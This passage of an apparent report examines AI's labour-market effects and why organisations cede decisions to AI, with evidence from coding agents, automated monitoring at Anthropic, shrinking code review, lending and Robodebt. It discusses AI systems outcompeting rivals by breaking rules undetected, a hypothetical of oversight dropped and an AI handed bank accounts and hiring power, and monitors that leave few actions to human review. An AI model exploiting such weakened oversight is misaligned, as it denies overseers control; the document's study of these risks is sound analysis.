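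Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for education halves the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well reduces the gap to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. But it isn't clear that one should adjust for education. If AI replaces skills that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect along with the effect of any unrelated trouble in the graduate job market.

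Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true figure behind that 2 could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% figure probably describes the ADP firms fairly well, but they are larger than average, and it would be rash to apply the figure to the whole country.

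### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists have blamed AI for a shift towards experienced workers that remote work caused. Inexperienced employees are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work from home, so firms with remote staff have reason to prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that are easiest to do from home are also largely the ones that AI can do. Lambert and Schindler's rankings of occupations on these two measures had a correlation of 0.77.

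Researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. An occupation's exposure to AI and its exposure to remote work each predict the decline in junior hiring when considered separately. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in occupations two standard deviations higher on either measure. When the researchers included both measures in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

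The timing also fits remote work better than AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI.

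Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to both points. In their payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the 18-point gap only to 15, and AI exposure still predicts a falling junior share of hires when they follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can. On timing, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, that loss had roughly returned them to their pre-pandemic position. A return to normal can therefore explain why the decline began before ChatGPT, but not why it continued for more than three years afterwards.

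AI exposure and the ability to work from home overlap so much that the dispute depends heavily on the few occupations where they differ. Lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers and receptionists have relatively high AI exposure but can rarely work from home. The payroll study classifies workers by age and the other study by the seniority of the role, which may be enough to change the result. Lambert and Schindler's results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not claim that AI has no effect on employment.

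The two causes might also have worked together. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks that machines could handle.

Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation for the payroll gap. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute the AI explanation, and rates did start to rise in March 2022. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. That adjustment relies on a pre-2020 measure that mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

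### Graduates and Danish workplaces

If AI were shutting recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should be rising. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They used data from June to August 2026 because they thought this might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

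Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which is within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% that TechRadar gives for earlier summers since 2022. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than either comparison group. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu did find some association between unemployment and remote work. A survey of this kind reaches few people in any one age group and occupation, so the study could have missed a small effect of AI.

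Humlum and Vestergaard had a more direct test, because they knew which workers and workplaces had adopted chatbots. They linked their survey to Danish government records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains.

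Employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut it any more than others did. For the period up to the end of 2024, this is the strongest evidence against AI as the direct cause. A similar comparison points to remote work as a possible cause. Lambert and Schindler found that firms that had offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 later hired a smaller proportion of juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations that had not.

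### How the findings can all be right

Payrolls can show fewer young programmers while graduate unemployment barely changes, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but now works in a shop still counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures for the second quarter of 2026, which put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% and underemployment, meaning work that doesn't usually require a degree, at 42%. Many graduates were underemployed before chatbots existed, so the 42% figure doesn't prove an AI effect.

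The Danish records end in December 2024, when the AI tools in use were mostly chatbots, and the American payroll gap has widened since then. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also misses any effect common to both. Suppose an insurer expects to buy claims software next year and has already stopped hiring trainee clerks. If a rival that has the software has stopped hiring them too, the comparison shows no effect, although AI changed what both firms did.

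The effects are clearer in freelance work, perhaps because a client who buys one piece of writing can replace the writer without reorganising anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of an online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. An employee's job usually combines many tasks, and a firm that automates one of them still needs someone for the rest. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks.

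### More code, but not much more software

AI has advanced furthest in programming, but even there a large gain in one task can add little to final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The multiples below are for developers who had adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that write code unattended.

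| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Some of the extra code may simply be wordier, but Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the people further along, who still have to review the changes and prepare the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. If the two start with equal shares of the cost, even an unlimited supply of code raises output at the next stage by only about 26%. (Pull requests rose by more than that partly because the newest tools can prepare the pull requests as well.)

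The effect on app use is smaller still. New apps have multiplied on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not increased in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them.

As long as a person must review each change, firms need reviewers, and the increase in code makes their time more valuable. But if customers don't want much more software, a firm whose programmers work twice as fast may eventually need fewer of them. The need for human review may also be temporary, since better tools could write code that needs less checking, or take over the checking. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

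### New kinds of work

Economists who expect people to remain in demand can point to a long record of new jobs. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) traced new job titles in the United States between 1940 and 2018, and found that most people now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Automation destroyed many jobs over those eight decades without leaving people short of work.

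AI is already creating new tasks. In the Danish survey, about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. The tasks included drafting with AI, checking its output and fitting it into the firm's procedures. Some people who had never used a chatbot had also taken on new tasks because of chatbots.

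The historical record is reassuring only if people keep getting the new tasks. A power loom could not repair looms, keep the mill's accounts or sell the cloth, so people did those jobs. AGI, by definition, could do the new work too, perhaps from the first day. The Danish examples show how this might happen. AI already drafts, and a person needs to check its output only while it makes mistakes it can't catch, or while the law or customers require a human check. The new tasks show that today's AI can't do all the work, but we can't infer from them whether the next eighty years will resemble the last eighty.

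Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures hardly capture new work, because they record how people apply AI to existing tasks. The measures may therefore miss the early stages of a recovery.

### What economic irrelevance would look like

If people are losing economic relevance, the effects should eventually reach experienced workers as well as beginners. Firms would dismiss people rather than just hire fewer, output would grow without employment or pay growing anywhere else, and new tasks would go straight to machines. Little of this is visible. Experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have kept pace with other workers of their age, and fewer people are leaving or losing their jobs than in 2022. Unemployment among all American workers was 4.1% in June 2026, according to KERA News. Changes in base pay have also differed little between more and less exposed jobs, but pay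 can be slow to adjust, and the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Weak hiring of young people is the only apparent sign that AI is replacing human work, and remote work may explain much of it. It would look more like the start of economic irrelevance if it spread to workers in their thirties and forties, or kept getting worse at firms where everyone works in the office.

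A sustained fall in the labour share would be stronger evidence than any of these. But the American labour share was already falling in the early 2000s, long before chatbots, so a drop of a percentage point or two would prove little. A steeper fall, concentrated in the industries that use AI most, would be hard to attribute to anything else. The Danish study comes close to testing for such a fall. It found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use paid as much in total wages as comparable workplaces that didn't. But calculating the labour share also requires data on firms' income, and Humlum and Vestergaard had no financial data on firms after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

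## Why would organisations cede decisions to AI?

Firms have replaced few people with AI so far, but they can cede decisions without replacing anyone. An insurer's managers may want a claims handler to judge every claim and still end up leaving the judgment to software, because whether they can afford human review depends on what their rivals do.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to give organisations a strong incentive to cede decisions to AI. They argue that once AI makes better and faster decisions about investments, supplies and staffing, companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a serious disadvantage, and some will go out of business.

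AI is also easy to copy. A claims handler takes years to train, and her employer can't duplicate her. If software judges claims as well as she does, a second copy costs only the compute it runs on. An insurer that relies on software could double its business in weeks, while one that relies on handlers must first recruit and train them, so investors have reason to prefer the former. (Copying has a drawback, which is that ten handlers make different mistakes and ten copies of a program make the same one.)

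Kulveit and colleagues add that the law burdens human labour more heavily than AI. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions. If a claims handler earns €40,000 and her employer pays another 20% in contributions, she costs the firm €48,000 a year, so software that does her job for €45,000 is cheaper. The difference in taxes can therefore favour software that is no better than the person. Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they say that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", since an insurer that refuses a valid claim breaks its contract whether a person or a program made the decision. They also expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace.

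### Why a reluctant firm gives way

Suppose two rival insurers would both rather keep people in charge. The scores in the table show how good each outcome is for one of them, counting both its profit and the value its managers place on human judgment.

| | Rival keeps its handlers | Rival cedes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps its handlers | 10 | 4 |
| Insurer cedes to AI | 12 | 7 |

The insurer and its rival each do better by ceding decisions, whatever the other does. Both therefore cede and score 7, although both could have scored 10 if neither had ceded. Hendrycks and colleagues call such situations collective action problems and expect them between armies as well as companies. They suggest that a military leader might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war.

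The problem would be much easier to solve if ceding alone scored 9 in the table instead of 12, because the insurer would then keep its handlers as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. In a story about automated warfare by Hendrycks and colleagues, the officers would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. If only trust is missing, reliable information about the other side might be enough. With a score of 12, each side would cede even if it were certain that the other would not, so only a binding rule would help.

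### Selection without intent

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that control can pass to AI even if nobody reasons this way. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies the conditions mainly to AI systems, but he also expects companies and countries that resist delegation to lose out to those that don't. Firms seem to meet the conditions. They differ in how much they delegate, they mostly stay the same from year to year, and those with lower costs tend to grow faster.

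Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. For an industry, it can be written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

where z is the share of its decisions that a firm has ceded, w is the factor by which the firm grows in a year, and a bar means an average over the industry, with large firms counting for more. The first term is selection. It is positive when the firms that cede more also grow more, even if no firm changes its ways. The second term covers changes inside firms, as when a manager copies a rival.

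Suppose that firms with a tenth of the market cede every decision to AI, the rest cede none, and the firms that cede grow 5% a year faster. Selection alone raises their market share from 10% to about 10.4% in the first year, 23% after 20 years and 56% after 50. If they grow 20% a year faster, their share reaches 81% after 20 years. So selection among firms is slow unless ceding decisions brings a very large advantage. A faster change would have to come mostly from managers copying their rivals, so managers' intentions still matter.

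Selection among AI systems could work much faster, because a firm can replace its software in a month. Hendrycks expects systems with weaker constraints to outcompete others. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught breaking it, so it will sometimes do worse for its owner. Firms may also prefer a system that rarely stops to ask for approval.

He also tells a story, which he labels hypothetical, about how oversight might end. People check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the check to save money. A company that used to give its AI detailed instructions for each advertisement now just asks for a new campaign. Because such an open-ended task involves spending and staffing, the AI gets access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

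A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a perfect checker finds no faults in 300 outputs, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The most important fault may be one that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, which a sample of 300 would probably miss.

### What review costs in time and money

Suppose an engineering firm uses AI to prepare building designs, and an engineer takes four hours to review each one. When the AI needs 20 hours for a design, review lengthens the job by 20%. If a better AI needs only one hour, the same four-hour review makes the job five times as long and accounts for most of the total time.

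The firm could hire more engineers, which would clear the backlog but not shorten the wait for any one design. It would also be expensive. If an AI runs day and night and takes 20 hours per design, it produces about eight designs a week, and one engineer working 40 hours can review ten. If the AI takes one hour per design, it produces 168 a week, and the firm needs 17 engineers to review them.

Whether review is worth paying for depends on how much faults cost and who bears that cost. Suppose 2% of designs are faulty, review catches three quarters of the faults, and each fault that gets through costs the firm $10,000. Review then saves the firm 0.02 × 0.75 × $10,000 = $150 per design. If it costs $400 per design, the firm drops it. But if each fault also costs other people, such as the building's occupants, $90,000, review is worth $1,500 per design to society as a whole. Dropping it then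 saves the firm $250 per design but leaves society as a whole $1,100 worse off.

The result changes as the AI improves.

| Faulty designs | Review saves the firm | Review saves everyone, including the firm | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $450 | $4,500 | $400 |
| 2% | $150 | $1,500 | $400 |
| 0.5% | $37.50 | $375 | $400 |

At a fault rate of 6%, the firm reviews every design out of self-interest. Between about 5.3% and 0.53%, it stops reviewing them, even though review would still be worth its cost once everyone's losses are counted. Below 0.53%, review is not worth its cost even by that measure, so a firm that cared only about the public good would stop too.

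This last case is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent enfeeblement by making firms pay for the damage they cause. An engineer who reviews designs stays in practice and could take the work back if she had to, but the calculation leaves out this benefit. A single firm has little reason to count it, because its own decision hardly changes how many capable engineers the country has.

### Formal and real authority

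A firm may also cede decisions to AI in practice while its staff still review them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this happens between people. A superior with formal authority, the right to decide, can overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. The subordinate then has real authority, or effective control over the decision, without formal authority.

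In their model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a good proposal with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is not and he is, she approves his. The subordinate's real authority is the chance that he ends up deciding:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a head of claims knows enough to judge 90% of her cases, and the software that advises her has a well-founded recommendation in half of all her cases. The software effectively decides the cases where she can't judge and it has such a recommendation, which is (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%. Some years later she has far more cases and can judge only 10% of them, while better software has a well-founded recommendation in 95%. It now effectively decides (1 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%, although her job title and her right to overrule it haven't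 changed.

An informed person or program decides 95% of cases in the first period and 95.5% in the second, so the department's output hardly changes. Whether the head of claims is worse off depends on how well the software's recommendations serve her aims. If a decision by the software is worth on average 90% as much to her as one of her own, the total value of the decisions to her falls by about 8%, and she saves a lot of effort. If it is worth only half as much, the total falls by 43%.

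The model implies that even a superior with plenty of time would check less as the software improved. Her benefit from learning a little more is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the value to her of the subordinate's preferred choice as a fraction of the value of her own. If α is 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that benefit from 0.55 to 0.145, or by almost three quarters.

Still, AI makes overload more likely. In Aghion and Tirole's model, even a well-run firm gives each superior more subordinates than she can properly supervise, partly because people show more initiative when nobody is likely to overrule them. The fixed cost of employing each subordinate limits how many she takes on. If subordinates cost nothing, she would want infinitely many and could give almost no attention to any of them. Copies of an AI system are not free, but they cost much less than employees.

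Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose the superior can investigate a proposal only after receiving it, and each day of investigation loses a day of the project's benefits. If she has a one in ten chance each day of finding the best option and α is 0.8, the model implies that she should immediately approve any project with a useful life of less than about 40 days. If α is 0.95, the limit rises to about 190 days (both figures ignore interest). Better recommendations therefore increase the range of projects she should approve without investigating.

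Superiors also intervene less where results are easy to measure. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, because financial targets were harder to set there. If the pattern holds for AI, firms will cede decisions about advertising well before decisions about research, because advertising produces sales figures within days.

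The model applies imperfectly to AI. In the model, delegation helps mainly by motivating the subordinate to gather information. Software presumably needs no such motivation, which removes one reason to delegate to it. The model also assumes that an uninformed superior would rather approve a proposal than do nothing. If some proposals could ruin the firm, she could refuse to approve any until the subordinate produced evidence that ruled out the ruinous ones. She wouldn't need to know the subject well if she could easily verify the evidence. So an AI system that supplies such evidence leaves her with more control than an equally accurate one that supplies only a recommendation.

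### A race measured in millionths of a second

Competition over speed has already left no time for human review in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Suppose a dealer has offered to sell a share for €100 when news breaks that makes it worth €101. She tries to cancel the offer while other traders try to accept it. Whoever's message arrives first is €1 better off, even if it arrives only a millionth of a second before the next.

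Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races between high-frequency traders using records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, and so show the losers as well as the winners. The sample was 2.2 billion messages to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, and the races made up about 20% of trading volume. They most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long, so a firm that required a trader to approve each order would lose these races.

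The average race is worth only about half the smallest amount a price can move, but across the world's stock markets the races are worth about $5 billion a year in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade promptly, by 17%.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the rules of the market for the arms race and proposes that exchanges hold frequent auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. The dealer in the example would usually have time to cancel. If she didn't, the buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards €101. A trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than the others would benefit only from news that arrives in the last 10 millionths of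 a second before an auction, or one ten-thousandth of the time.

This rule would remove most of the reward for speed without requiring any firm to be slower than its rivals. But it would not bring back human review, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to consider an order.

Exchanges have had little reason to adopt auctions. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) models exchanges that compete their trading fees down but make money by selling fast access. Auctions would make that access much less valuable, so exchanges keep the inefficient design. Companies that sell AI could have a similar interest in keeping their customers racing each other, at least if they charge extra for speed.

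Auctions might not be an improvement overall. The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from auctions to continuous trading in March 2020 (World Federation of Exchanges, *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?*). Dealers then lost substantially more to traders with newer information, as the theory predicts, but other trading costs fell and offset part of the loss (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*). In Europe, *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* links the growth of such auctions to smaller losses of this kind, but also to lower liquidity and less informative prices. European auctions operate alongside continuous trading, so they are not a full test of the proposal. They are no longer rare, however. In 2025 their volume passed 10% of that in ordinary public trading on the four main European exchanges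 (Bossard, *Periodic auctions*).

Trading shows that competition can take people out of individual decisions completely. People have not clearly lost control of the business, because they still choose the strategies, limit the losses and can stop the programs. But these controls can be too slow. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, though the market soon recovered. Few other industries reward speed as much. An insurer that settles a claim in five hours instead of one will probably keep the customer.

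### Where the pressure weakens

Review lowers the engineering firm's profit by $250 per design, since it costs $400 and saves $150. Whether the firm can afford this depends on competition. Suppose a design costs it $4,000 without review, including the expected cost of faults, and sells for $5,000. The firm can pay for review and still make $750. If rivals without reviewers push the price down to $4,100, it loses $150 on each design and must drop review or close. A monopoly or a government office isn't under this pressure. Its managers may still cede decisions to clear a backlog or save effort, but competition doesn't force them to.

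Liability can make review profitable even in a competitive market. At a fault rate of 2%, the firm breaks even on review once each fault costs it about $26,700. It already bears $10,000 per fault, so a court would have to make it pay a little under a fifth of the $90,000 that falls on others. But Aghion and Tirole describe a legal view that could weaken this incentive. On that view, courts take account of how much control a superior really has, so directors and parent companies should bear more liability if they oversee fewer activities. A firm might then reduce its liability by giving each manager more AI systems than she could supervise.

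Customers could also pay for human judgment. If they would pay over $250 more for a design that an engineer had reviewed, the firm would keep its engineers. But the firm would have to convince customers that the review was genuine, and they can see an engineer's signature but not whether she read the design. They could easily end up paying for an engineer's formal authority while the software has the real authority.

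If AI makes worse decisions than people, competition should favour the firms that keep people in charge, but only if the mistakes come to light soon enough to hurt the firms that made them. An insurer that pays too many claims will see the losses in that year's accounts. An insurer whose software underprices 30-year policies may look like the most efficient firm in the industry for a decade, and by then its more careful rivals may have copied it or closed.

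## Which decisions have organisations already ceded?

Organisations cede decisions by degrees, and four levels are enough to sort most cases. In the insurer's claims department, they would look like this:

| Level | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | Fills in the file | Judges the claim |
| AI recommends | Proposes to pay or refuse | Accepts or rejects the proposal before it takes effect |
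| AI decides subject to veto | Pays or refuses | Can step in, but the decision goes ahead if she does nothing |
| AI decides alone | Pays or refuses | Nothing, unless the customer complains |

The insurer formally cedes the decision when it moves from the second level to the third, but its handler may already have lost real authority by then. Placing a case on the scale therefore requires knowing both whether people can overrule the software and how often they do.

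### Writing code and choosing what to build

The evidence is richest in software, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change and who approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had earlier claimed 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim in autumn 2025. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Google and OpenAI now also report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. All three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have an interest in reporting high numbers.

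The share of code lines written by AI is weak evidence of who made the decisions, because a programmer can specify exactly what a function should do, leave only the typing to AI, and then read the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

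Users mostly let Claude decide how to do a task but still set the goal themselves, though Claude already makes 30% of the planning decisions. Execution is roughly at the third level, since Claude takes about ten actions after each instruction and the user can object after seeing the results. Experts cede more of the work than novices, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with about five, so lack of knowledge is not the main reason people delegate here. The study leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which make up a substantial share of use and probably get the least supervision.

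Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could choose the direction of research. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had sent a session off course and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. That figure is high partly because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that ceded these choices today would probably do worse, at least where its researchers are choosing well.

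### How much research does Claude "lead"?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

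"Leads" is a strong word for this, because a person still sets the task and has to approve the result. Formally, the finished work is only a recommendation, even if Claude has made hundreds of smaller choices in producing it. But the person's approval adds little if she doesn't understand what she is approving, and Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require her to.

The 26% figure is also uncertain. Claude models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records could easily mislead any rater, human or AI, because an agent documents everything it does, while a researcher may not write down her most important thinking.

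METR, an outside non-profit that assesses AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It concluded that people remain in control and use AI mainly as a research assistant, but that fully autonomous contributions may soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is reassuring about the present but hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

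Supervision of the agents is itself largely automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitoring program checked each action before it ran. The program examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second program checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Staff could not read a billion decisions, so some arrangement like this is unavoidable at this scale, but people now use their veto only on cases that software has picked for them. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got past both programs.

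### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of how review changes inside an ordinary firm. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (changes submitted for review) they completed each month.

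| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, yet the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the extra reviewing was also superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

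The officer had set a target for output and none for review. The company ceded part of its quality control as a by-product.

It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed about the same, and developers adopting AI did not have more of their changes reversed. The automated reviewer may catch what people used to catch, or many of the old reviews may have been a formality. Anthropic says its own automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which human reviewers had missed. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, including code that works but is hard to maintain. They studied one company, which paid for unlimited use of AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so few others are likely to have moved as fast.

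Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, people review about 80% of pull requests that AI didn't write, but under 30% of those from accounts that run fleets of agents. The review rate for AI-written pull requests in general was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for those AI didn't write, and this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Human review seems to drop sharply when agents submit work in bulk, more than when a programmer simply uses AI.

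### Hiring, lending and management

Employers who use AI to screen applicants usually say that a person makes the choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI recommendations influence that choice. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview from a set of CVs, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. Those who saw recommendations severely biased towards one racial group followed them about 90% of the time, so software that could only recommend largely determined the result. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the outcome, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may take more care.

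Some lenders have reached the fourth level. Upstart, an American company that arranges loans for banks, reported that about 91% of its loans in 2024 went from application to funding without its staff having to act. People still choose the lending criteria and can change them, but nobody at Upstart judges whether a typical borrower should get the money, which loan officers used to do.

In management, organisations can cede more of a decision to software in practice than on paper. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal sued Uber after it shut them out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's part in some of the dismissals was little more than symbolic, and treated those decisions as automated.

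### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear public example of a government automating accusations. Between 2015 and 2019, the agency that pays welfare benefits compared the earnings people had reported to it with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated how much they had been overpaid.

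Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and lived on benefits for the second half. The system would average her earnings to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to. A clerk with a calculator could have done the same division, but automation allowed it to be done in many more cases. Previously, staff had investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. The new scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

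Many people could have overruled the system. Staff still had the legal power to obtain the missing pay records, but the scheme saved money because they didn't have to. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Ministers approved the scheme the next year based on a proposal that left this problem out. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The government did not change its practice or appeal these decisions. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling against it. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not published, so most other recipients never heard of them.

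In November 2019 the government conceded a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, and stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later agreed to refund or cancel debts that a federal judge put at more than A$1.7 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

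### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

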